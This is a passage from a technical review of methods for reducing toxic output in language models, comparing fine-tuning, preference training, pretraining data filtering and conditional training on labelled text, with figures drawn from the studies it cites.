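Filtering reduced toxic continuations by 5% for Llama and 3% for Falcon, while reinforcement learning reduced them by 34% and 30%. If the team used the same 5,000 evaluation prompts as in their main ToxiGen experiment, the reductions from filtering are small enough to be due to chance. The models trained with reinforcement learning lost slightly more general knowledge than the filtered ones, but when a larger language model compared their outputs in pairs, it preferred the reinforcement learning model 53% of the time.

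This is the clearest result against imitation among these fine-tuning experiments, but it overstates imitation's disadvantage. The ToxiGen classifier was used as the filter, the reward and the evaluation metric. That favors reinforcement learning, which directly optimizes the evaluation score and can exploit the classifier's mistakes. Meng and colleagues also write that, in a related experiment, they sampled outputs for the reinforcement learning arm from the evaluation prompts. If that wording is accurate, the model in that experiment was trained on the same prompts used to evaluate it. The reward was also a classifier's score rather than human feedback, so the result shows what a reward aimed at reducing toxicity can do, not what RLHF usually does.

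Fine-tuning on filtered text had little effect, even though 80 written answers had a large one. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned on filtered text learns to avoid toxic output in ordinary contexts, but sees nothing like a toxic prompt during fine-tuning. The SFT objective covers only the fine-tuning texts. If none of them contains a hostile prompt, the model's behaviour after one can change only by generalization from calmer prompts, and otherwise stays as it was after pretraining. Filtering makes this worse, because a classifier usually rejects the whole of a text that opens with toxic language, including any civil reply that follows. The filtered set therefore contains plenty of polite text but few examples of polite responses to abuse.

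A person writing demonstrations can supply those examples. Solaiman and Dennison did roughly this when they picked questions that GPT-3 had handled badly and had a writer answer them well. "Curated text" can therefore mean either demonstrations of good behaviour in difficult situations or a fine-tuning set with the bad text removed, and the evidence for the first is much better. Reinforcement learning can also avoid the problem, as long as its training prompts include hostile ones, because it scores the model's own replies.

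Another experiment by Meng and colleagues fits the view that models become more toxic by imitating toxic text, not merely by being exposed to it. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic. When the training loss covered the comments as well as the labels, so that the model had to learn to predict both, the average toxicity of its output on other prompts rose from 0.315 to 0.344. When the loss covered only the labels, the average stayed at 0.314. Both models were trained on the same comments, and both became better at recognizing toxicity. The effect is modest and seems to rest on one training run per condition.

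### When the preferred answers are toxic

Developers often run SFT on the winning answers from human comparisons instead of writing or filtering demonstrations. Li and colleagues did this in their comparison of training stages, using about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT, then fell back to about its starting level after preference training.

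It is not surprising that SFT on the winning answers failed to reduce toxicity, because an answer only has to be better than the one next to it to win. If both answers to a provocative question are offensive, the less offensive one wins, and the model is then trained to imitate it. In this dataset, 5.7% of the winning answers were toxic, compared with 4.3% of the documents in WebText, although short answers and web pages are not quite comparable. On prompts like those in the dataset, a model that imitated the winning answers perfectly would produce at least one toxic answer in five attempts about a quarter of the time.

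Preference training could also use the losing answers, which are left out of SFT, but they provided only a weak signal. Their average toxicity score was 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the winning answers. The reward model that Li and colleagues used for PPO scored the human-preferred answer higher in only 69% of held-out pairs.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with toxic and non-toxic prompts, pairing each with a system prompt that asked for moral behaviour and with one that encouraged abuse, and found the same pattern in all four settings. SFT seems to have had no net effect on toxicity because the dataset contained little useful signal about it. The training was strong enough to change other behaviour, since it more than doubled the models' agreement with stereotypes. A fairer test of imitation would remove the toxic preferred answers from the dataset, or replace them with better ones,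 before SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that their method for tracing a model's behaviour to individual training examples could help with this, but they didn't retrain the models on a cleaned set.

In a more recent study of reasoning models by Kini and colleagues, SFT on reasoning traces raised toxicity more than reinforcement learning did, but nobody had chosen those traces for low toxicity either. In both cases, imitation did badly when the training text didn't show the desired behaviour.

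### Llama 2 and its descendants

Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, seems at first to offer stronger evidence for RLHF. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FFT*, tested the base models, Meta's own chat versions (trained with SFT and then RLHF) and Vicuna, a chat model that an outside group made from Llama 2 with SFT alone. They took 526 questions written to provoke toxic answers and wrapped each one in a jailbreak prompt, which asked for one "aligned" and one "unaligned" answer. Perspective then scored the unaligned answer, or the whole response if the model didn't provide one. Cui and colleagues report non-toxicity, so the scores here are subtracted from 1:

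| Model | Training after pretraining | Toxicity, 7B | Toxicity, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | none | 0.285 | 0.281 |
| Vicuna | SFT | 0.419 | 0.341 |
| Llama 2-Chat | SFT and RLHF | 0.120 | 0.130 |

On this measure, Vicuna was more toxic than the base model at both sizes, although Cui and colleagues conclude that SFT is important for making models harmless. They also asked GPT-4 to judge each answer together with its question, to catch replies such as "Yes, it's common sense" that are toxic only in context. By that standard, Vicuna was less toxic than the base model at 7 billion parameters and slightly more toxic at 13 billion. Llama 2-Chat was much less toxic than either model on both measures.

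Vicuna probably did poorly in part because, again, it follows instructions. A base model tends to ramble on from the jailbreak prompt, while an instruction-following model can write the unaligned answer that the prompt is meant to elicit. But Llama 2-Chat also follows instructions, and it gave fewer unaligned answers than OpenAI's models did.

RLHF could be the reason for this, but the two chat models differ in almost everything else too. Different teams trained them on different data, and Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2's developers used proprietary data with additional safety labels. Vicuna's training data may have had no examples of refusing a request for abusive text. To isolate the effect of RLHF, we would need to compare Llama 2-Chat with the model Meta had after its own SFT stage, which Cui and colleagues didn't test. Their results show that SFT doesn't make a model civil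 by itself, but not that SFT on Meta's safety data would have failed.

### How later fine-tuning erodes the gains

Fine-tuning on curated demonstrations may make a model less toxic, but many users then fine-tune it again for their own purposes, which can undo some of the improvement even if their data are harmless.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model and Mistral-7B, both of which they describe as instruction-tuned. Each fine-tuning run used 14,624 ordinary questions and answers from one of two public instruction datasets, Dolly or Alpaca, in versions without safety-related questions. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark covering hate speech, crime, bad professional advice and other risks. In every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original had.

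When the models did not refuse requests for hate speech, Fraser and colleagues scored their answers with Perspective. Fine-tuning changed the toxicity of the Llama model's answers little, but it raised the average, maximum and spread of Mistral's scores. Even with an average of around 0.3, some answers could be extremely abusive. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, the fine-tuned Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy (0.04), while the fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of slurs and insults (0.90).

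The researchers also tested whether the loss of safety came from the content of the new text or from fine-tuning itself. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers instead of the original ones. These models fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than the models trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, one pass over the data made the model slightly safer than before fine-tuning, though more passes made it slightly less safe. The loss of safety therefore came mostly from imitating harmless text that differed from what the model would have written.

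Dolly and Alpaca contain almost nothing toxic, yet imitating them weakened the model's refusals. This is evidence against the idea that a model simply becomes as good or as bad as the text it imitates. The data may still explain the result, because these datasets also contain no refusals, and a model that sees thousands of questions answered and none declined may learn to answer everything. In that case the harm would come from what the data leaves out, much as it did when Meng and colleagues filtered their training text.

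Fine-tuning can also erode the safety of models trained with human feedback. Fraser and colleagues review earlier studies in which Llama 2-Chat, which had gone through RLHF, became less safe after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics or on Alpaca. In other studies they cite, fine-tuning on a few hundred deliberately harmful examples removed most of GPT-4's safeguards. Their own experiments don't separate safety gained through SFT from safety gained through preference training, so they don't show which lasts longer.

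Unlike the other models, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning than before. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface, and they suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after customers' fine-tuning. A company can do this when it runs the fine-tuning itself, but it can't control what people train a model to imitate once it has published the weights.

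## Removing toxic text before pretraining

Fine-tuning on polite text seems to leave a base model's responses to hostile prompts largely unchanged from pretraining. Data filtering removes every document with a toxicity score above a chosen threshold before pretraining starts.

Let $s(x)$ be the toxicity score of document $x$ and $\tau$ the threshold. If the original text comes from the distribution $P$, the model now imitates

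$$P_\tau(x) = \frac{P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x) \le \tau]}{\Pr_{x' \sim P}[s(x') \le \tau]},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for documents that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. A perfect imitator of $P_\tau$ would never write a document that scores above $\tau$. It would also pay no penalty for leaving such documents out, because they no longer occur in the training text.

The formula is less reassuring about hostile prompts. Suppose the filter removes every document that contains a certain insult. $P_\tau$ then gives any prompt containing the insult a probability of zero, so the probability of any continuation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A real model still generates a continuation, but the filtered text doesn't determine what it will be.

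### Word lists, classifiers and likelihoods

The simplest filter is a blocklist. The original version of C4, a widely used crawl of the English-language web, leaves out every page that contains any word from a public list of obscenities. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues object that blocklists miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words and remove scholarly pages that quote them.

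A classifier such as Perspective takes more context into account, but it needs a threshold, and the same threshold can remove very different amounts of text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) removed 24% of C4 with a threshold of 0.5, yet *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) reports that only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher. The 2023 paper used a version of C4 without the blocklist, so it contained more obscenity, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

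Ngo and colleagues used a language model as the filter. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 GB of unfiltered web text. Then they wrote four "trigger phrases" that summed up the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American" and a sentence asserting white superiority. For each document $d$ and trigger phrase $t$, they appended the phrase to the opening of the document and computed $\log p(t \mid d)$, the log-likelihood of the phrase in that context. A high value means that the phrase is a likely continuation, which suggests that the document shares its outlook. After applying a blocklist, they removed every document for which any phrase scored above −4.0, which made the corpus 3.7% smaller.

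Eleven of their colleagues labeled a sample of documents by hand. They judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked to keep. The filter was much better than chance, but 83% of what it marked for removal was harmless, and another 6% discussed or opposed hateful views. One removed page was a newspaper's rules asking readers to keep their comments civil.

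The filter also missed many harmful documents. If these shares hold for a filter that removes 3.7% of the documents, it catches about 35% of the harmful ones, and removing the top 10% would catch about 61%. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, and smaller scoring models did not reliably find the right documents.

The team trained models with 355 million parameters on each version of the corpus and scored 5,000 continuations of RealToxicityPrompts from each. Maximum toxicity was 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with the blocklist, and 0.78 with the blocklist and all four trigger phrases. A model filtered with just one of the phrases scored 0.75, although the four together should remove at least as much text as any one of them. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore probably noise, but the drop from 0.93 to 0.78 is less likely to be.

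Ngo and colleagues got almost the same result without retraining from scratch. They took the model trained on the blocklist-filtered corpus and trained it for another 30,000 steps on the likelihood-filtered corpus, which lowered its maximum toxicity from 0.88 to 0.80. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on filtered text, toxicity hardly changed. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of training. At Ngo and colleagues' batch size, 30,000 steps is about 24 billion tokens, or 8% of the original pretraining, which is closer to a second round of pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning.

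### How far toxicity falls

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran the most informative test of classifier filtering. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions of it filtered with much stricter Perspective thresholds than most developers would use, then ran the full RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. The last three columns give toxicity probability over 25 attempts.

| Training text | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
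|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Filtering clearly reduces toxicity, and removing the worst 15% of documents accounts for much of the reduction. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, these figures would correspond to toxic text in 7.8% of continuations for the unfiltered model, 3.9% after removing that 15%, and 2.1% after removing 78%. But the model trained on the most strictly filtered text still produced at least one toxic continuation for two in five toxic prompts, although that text contained almost nothing that Perspective scored as even slightly toxic.

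Strict filtering cut expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.72 to 0.47, or by 35%. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored 33% and 23% lower than their base models on the same metric. Those models are larger and newer, and the prompts and classifier may also have differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that strict filtering can have an effect of about the same size as a developer's entire post-training.

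Milder cleaning appears to do little about hostile prompts. WebText, the training corpus of GPT-2, has about seven times as large a share of toxic documents as C4. Without a prompt, GPT-2 was accordingly more toxic than the unfiltered C4 model, with a toxicity probability of 0.33 against 0.16. After toxic prompts the two were practically equal, at 0.88 and 0.87. (The models also differ in architecture and size.)

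Longpre and colleagues found something similar when they removed whole sources of text. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some of the models, they used the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, and left out one kind of source. Books had more profane and sexual content than any other kind. Leaving them out lowered the model's toxicity from 45.4% to 43.5% after non-toxic prompts, and from 88.9% to 87.4% after toxic prompts. Leaving out Wikipedia raised the figure for non-toxic prompts to 49.4%, presumably because the remaining text was ruder on average.

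Some of the toxicity that Perspective measured in the strictly filtered DeepMind model was classifier error. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the improvement was real. But when Perspective scored a heavily detoxified model's continuation above 0.75, the raters usually found it harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5. The true rate after toxic prompts is therefore probably well below the one in the table, but we can't determine how far below from the Perspective scores.

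The same team also tried a method that requires no retraining. They had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, scored them with a separate classifier, and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the least toxic of the four if none scored that low. Toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell to 0.31, compared with 0.41 for strict pretraining filtering, which removed 78% of the training documents. The method also needs much less computation during training than filtering does, but it requires extra computation every time the model writes.

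### Filtering against preference training

None of these experiments included a model trained on preferences. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with direct preference optimization (DPO) in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained four small models (160 million to about 1 billion parameters) on four passes through a billion tokens of web text.

For word filtering, they replaced every training example that contained a word on a blocklist. For classifier filtering, they replaced every example that Detoxify scored above 0.25. The replacements were clean text, so that all the models trained on the same amount. For DPO, they fine-tuned the unfiltered model on an existing set of preference pairs about toxicity. They then scored 25 continuations of each prompt with Detoxify and with a second classifier, trained on ToxiGen to detect subtler hate. The table shows expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts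 for Pythia-1B, the largest of the three Pythia models they trained from scratch.

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | All prompts, ToxiGen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.811 | 0.360 | 0.548 |
| Word filtering | 0.458 | 0.621 | 0.294 | 0.450 |
| Classifier filtering | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.404 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.660 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.160 | 0.076 | 0.245 |

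Classifier filtering matched DPO here and did better by Detoxify's scores. Its overall toxicity score was lower for all four models because it did much better after toxic prompts. DPO did better after non-toxic prompts for the three Pythia models, but filtering did better for Llama-3.2-1B. Even the blocklist beat DPO after toxic prompts for three of the four models.

Part of filtering's lead comes from the choice of evaluation classifier. Coalson and colleagues filtered with the same classifier that they used for evaluation, to give filtering its best case. When the ToxiGen classifier scored the outputs instead, filtering and DPO were about equal overall (0.404 and 0.401). Filtering still did better after toxic prompts (0.519 against 0.573 for DPO), so using the same classifier to filter and evaluate does not fully explain that advantage.

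Results on other prompts were mixed. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, filtering beat DPO for three of the four models. On BOLD, which uses Wikipedia sentences about people and groups, DPO won for all four, by a wide margin for Pythia-1B (0.095 against 0.165). Coalson and colleagues point out that the preference data also came from Wikipedia. Each method seems to have done best on prompts similar to the text it was applied to. The filter changed everything the model learned from the web, while the preference pairs covered a narrower range of situations.

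This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether filtering can match preference training, and here it did. Whether filtering can match RLHF as large developers practise it remains uncertain. The team took the DPO settings from earlier work instead of tuning them for these models, and the preference pairs didn't include the tens of thousands of varied comparisons used to train InstructGPT. No people rated the outputs. Models this small, trained on so little text, may also have learned little good behaviour for preference training to bring out.

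IF-Guide, the team's own method, did far better than either. It starts from influence functions, which estimate how much a model's probability of writing a certain output would change if a training example counted for slightly more. Coalson and colleagues compute this influence for every token, once for a set of toxic outputs and once for harmless ones, and take the difference. They then mark at most 2% of the training tokens, the ones that contribute most to toxicity along with their immediate neighbours. If $T$ is the set of marked positions in a document, the model trains to minimize

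$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first sum is the ordinary imitation objective. The second has the opposite sign, so the model lowers its loss by making the marked tokens less likely.

Because of the sign change, IF-Guide isn't imitation, even though it uses no human comparisons and no outputs from the model being trained. It penalizes the model for predicting toxic tokens, whereas a filter only removes toxic text from the training data. In an earlier attempt, the team used a simpler influence score to find the worst documents and deleted them. Deleting up to 10% of the text lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half lowered it by 33% but made the model considerably less fluent. IF-Guide also found toxic tokens more accurately than the earlier method, so we can't credit the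 whole improvement to the penalty.

On held-out web text, IF-Guide's penalty raised Pythia-1B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 18.7 to 22.2, while filtering left it almost unchanged at 18.6.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering pretraining data has worked much better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic language. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. A blocklist picked out documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these. A milder version, used for the last stage of training, removed only those that a classifier also flagged.

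On multiple-choice questions about the removed biology, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the milder filter scored 33.9%. Filtering hardly changed general knowledge. The filtered models also resisted later fine-tuning meant to restore the removed knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

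O'Brien and colleagues noticed that studies of models filtered for toxic and harmful text had not found effects this durable. They propose that the difference depends on what is filtered out. Knowledge such as the steps of a laboratory protocol is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model that has never seen them can't work it out. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, needs only a certain style of response, so restoring it requires teaching the model very little.

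To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, who had pretrained one on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxicity and other harms. They attacked both models in several ways and measured how well the models complied with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was substantially more vulnerable than the unfiltered one when the prompt included several examples of harmful compliance.

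This result fits the hypothesis but is only indirect evidence about toxicity, because the test measured compliance with harmful requests, which can change a great deal while toxicity stays the same. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending the result to large ones. The hypothesis still allows for filtering to reduce toxicity. The DeepMind models did write much less toxic text under ordinary testing, but nobody attacked them to see how long the reduction would last.

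The biology models hadn't learned the dangerous material, but they could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt. Something similar may help to explain why the strictly filtered DeepMind model still writes toxic text after two in five toxic prompts. A toxic prompt could supply some of the vocabulary and tone that the filter removed, and a model that has learned to continue text in the same style needs little else to write insults.

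Preference training may leave even more toxic habits in place. Coalson and colleagues read next-word predictions from Pythia-1B's intermediate layers, on prompts where the base model's next word was toxic. The DPO model's predictions followed the base model's until the last three layers, where the average probability of the toxic word fell from 0.16 to 0.13. When the team added adversarial suffixes to prompts for the 410-million-parameter model, attack success rates reached about 40% for both the base model and the DPO model, and 22% for IF-Guide. They didn't run either test on the filtered models, so it's unknown whether filtering removes toxic habits more thoroughly than DPO.

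### What else the model loses

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data may make a model worse at recognizing toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on the internal representations of their most strictly filtered model, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic text found, was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. Longpre and colleagues also found that stricter toxicity filters made their models worse at detecting hate speech after fine-tuning. The best detector on every dataset was a model pretrained with an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic text. This matters for content moderation and for any safety method that relies on a model to judge its own output.

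Other abilities suffer too. Longpre and colleagues tested their C4 models on question-answering tasks that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Perspective threshold | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

They acknowledge that the loss may be due to the smaller amount of text. But their inverse filter also removed text, though only 8% of it, and the score rose by 1.7. So the toxic documents, or something that tends to accompany them, seem to help for reasons other than the amount of text. Toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, and a model may learn things from long texts that it can't learn from short ones.

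The strictest DeepMind filter did more damage. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a story passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The model predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Loss per token rose most on toxic text, by 34% on the most toxic documents compared with 7% on the least toxic. The larger increase is partly intended, since developers want the model to be bad at writing toxic text. People who read the model's continuations found them about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant as those produced without the filter.

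A lighter filter may barely reduce a model's performance. Ngo and colleagues' likelihood-filtered model scored 67.5% on LAMBADA, compared with 68.0% without filtering. The model filtered with the blocklist alone scored only 62.2%. They take this as a sign that the likelihood filter improved the corpus, which is questionable because the likelihood-filtered corpus is just the blocklist-filtered one with more documents removed. When they continued training the blocklist model on this smaller corpus, its accuracy stayed at 61.9%. They also suggested that filtered models do worse on benchmarks partly because the benchmarks contain offensive text, but removing such examples from the tests did not help the filtered model.

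Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether any filtering benefits a model's abilities in the long run. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, they applied five common filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the raw web archive behind C4 and similar corpora. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of many sizes on each version, for as long as it took to get the best result. Small models always did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner.

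They repeated the comparison with larger samples and extrapolated to the whole of Common Crawl, about 240 trillion tokens. They estimated that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around $10^{30}$ training operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Until training runs reach that size, they expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the bottleneck.

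Mohri and colleagues filter for English, non-repetitive text of good general quality, and they measure prediction loss and performance on standard benchmarks, so their result is not direct evidence about toxicity. For now, developers can hope that removing bad pages also makes a model more capable. If Mohri and colleagues are right, that benefit will eventually disappear, and developers will have to justify a toxicity filter by its effect on the model's behaviour alone.

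Their explanation also gives a reason not to expect toxicity to disappear as models get larger. They suggest that a large enough model can process junk separately from good text, so the junk doesn't harm its other predictions. Text that teaches the wrong continuation, such as many repetitions of "The capital of France is Copenhagen", does harm them. If the goal is a civil model, a hostile reply to a hostile remark is also a wrong continuation, and a bigger model trained on unfiltered text would learn it more accurately.

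### Whose text disappears

Welbl and colleagues tested how Perspective's bias against minority speech affects a model trained on text filtered with Perspective. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the loss for female actors more. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened those predictions the most.

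Filtering also widened the gap in how well the model predicted different dialects. African-American English makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, and the unfiltered model already predicted tweets in it much worse than tweets in white-aligned English (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77).

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by examining the quality of detoxified models' text. These models did worse when the input was in African-American English or mentioned a minority group. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to toxicity datasets in which certain dialects and identity words happen to occur alongside abuse, so detoxification methods learn to avoid those dialects and words as well as the abuse. The methods they cite as examples steer a trained model away from toxic text instead of filtering its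 training data, so the DeepMind experiments are more direct evidence about pretraining filters.

Loss figures can also understate the damage. Suppose a filter on a model's output accepts any given passage with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered model then writes that passage with at least $\varepsilon$ times its old probability, so the loss per token on a passage of $n$ tokens rises by no more than

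$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

For a passage of 100 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the change in loss is 0.046. A filter could therefore block 99 of every 100 passages about actresses and barely change the loss. Welbl and colleagues, who derived this bound, think the same concern applies to filters on training data. So a small gap in loss between groups doesn't prove that the model still writes about them.

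Human raters found the filtered model less toxic after prompts in both African-American and white-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. Average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. With standard errors of up to 0.04, the two dialects were indistinguishable both before and after filtering. Perspective still scored the filtered model's continuations as considerably more toxic when the prompts were in African-American English. The main harm to minorities in these results is that the filtered model models their language less well and writes less about them. A toxicity score doesn't measure that harm, and may even improve because of it.

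### Filters in combination

For years, most developers did not filter for toxicity. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known language models released up to early 2023. All 17 had some filter for quality, but only four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM) had one for toxicity. In the researchers' experiments, quality filters made models more likely to write toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, since quality classifiers rate them highly and they contain a lot of profanity. But books can't be the whole reason, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxicity.

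Developers can also combine a toxicity filter with later safeguards. On toxic prompts, Welbl and colleagues' strictest pretraining filter gave a toxicity probability of 0.41, and choosing among four outputs of the unfiltered model gave 0.31. Combining the two methods gave 0.08 on toxic prompts and 0.01 on non-toxic ones. Coalson and colleagues applied DPO after IF-Guide, which lowered Pythia-1B's expected maximum toxicity from 0.118 to 0.097 but slightly raised Llama-3.2-1B's. They didn't try DPO on the filtered models, which would have shown whether preference training still helps after the most toxic text is removed.

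O'Brien and colleagues applied a later safeguard, circuit breaking, to the filtered chat model that had been very vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful examples and preserve them on harmless ones. It was effective against the attacks that filtering alone did not stop, but it requires training on examples of the harmful behaviour, the kind of text that a filter removes.

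## Pretraining on text labelled by quality

Conditional training keeps toxic text in the corpus but labels it. The model can then learn what abuse looks like and how people respond to it, and developers can use the labels to prompt it for civil text.

### How the labels work

In the version that Korbak and colleagues tested, developers take four steps:

1. They split every document into sentences and have a classifier score each sentence for toxicity.
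2. They put a "good" token in front of each sentence that scores below a threshold, and a "bad" token in front of the others. Both tokens are new to the model's vocabulary.
3. They pretrain a model on the labelled text with the ordinary imitation objective.
4. When the model writes, they start it off with the "good" token and stop it from producing either label itself.

An invented three-sentence document, with invented scores, might look like this in training:

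| Label | Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| good | The council met on Tuesday to discuss the bridge. | 0.0004 |
| bad | Only an idiot would vote for this plan. | 0.97 |
| good | The vote is next week. | 0.0004 |

The model sees the labels and the sentences but not the scores. If $x^i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ sentences and $c^i$ is its label, training maximizes

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i})\Big].$$

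The first term trains the model to guess whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The second trains it to write a sentence that fits the label. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes this as imitating internet text conditioned on alignment scores.

In theory, a perfect imitator that starts from the "good" label writes its opening sentence exactly as if a filter had removed every opening sentence above the toxicity threshold from its training text. But because labelling keeps all the text in training, the model can still learn whatever knowledge the toxic documents contain.

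This equivalence covers only the opening sentence. The developers block both labels after that, so the model writes later sentences without a label. Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of training sentences unlabelled, and a perfect imitator would learn from these that an unlabelled sentence could be good or bad. Later sentences stay civil only if a civil opening makes civil text more likely, or if the network in practice applies the first label to the whole passage.

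### From control codes to quality labels

Researchers first used such labels to control topic and style. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on text that always began with a control code $c$, so the model learned $p(x \mid c)$ instead of $p(x)$. It had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on about 140 GB of text, according to Hugging Face's *CTRL* documentation. The codes recorded where each text came from. *BOLD* (2021) explains that "Wikipedia" stood for the English Wikipedia, and "Opinion" and "Thought" each stood for a single Reddit forum. Since the source of each text was already known, nobody had to judge its quality.

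A year later, Gehman and colleagues used labels to reduce toxicity. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 web documents, put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token in front of a random sample of them, and then started every test prompt with the "nontoxic" token. This worked less well than fine-tuning on non-toxic documents alone. The labels were introduced only after GPT-2's ordinary pretraining, and each one covered a whole document. Korbak and colleagues instead used labels during ordinary pretraining, and they report that labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

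### Five ways to use a toxicity score

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same kind of score during pretraining, and with plain imitation. They trained 124-million-parameter models, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens (about 1.95 million documents) from the Pile. Detoxify supplied the scores. The researchers call this "human feedback", but the only human judgments were the comment ratings in Detoxify's training data, and no people compared the models' outputs.

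The filter discarded documents whose sentences had too high an average toxicity score, and the model made several passes over the rest, so that it trained on the same number of tokens as the others. Unlikelihood training imitates the good sentences, but for every token $x_j$ of a bad sentence it maximizes

$$\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})\big),$$

which pushes the probability of that token down. The last two methods come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of scored examples. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-likelihood of each sentence by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where the reward $R$ is minus the toxicity score. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after adjusting the reward by a prediction of what it would be.

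The team measured toxicity by having each model write 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens and averaging their Detoxify scores. The models wrote without a prompt, except that conditionally trained models were given the "good" label. They measured ability by fine-tuning each model on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

| Objective | Toxicity of unprompted text | GLUE average |
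|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.0141 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 0.0011 (lowest) | 71.4 |
| Filtering | second lowest | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | well below plain imitation | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | slightly below plain imitation | 66.0 |
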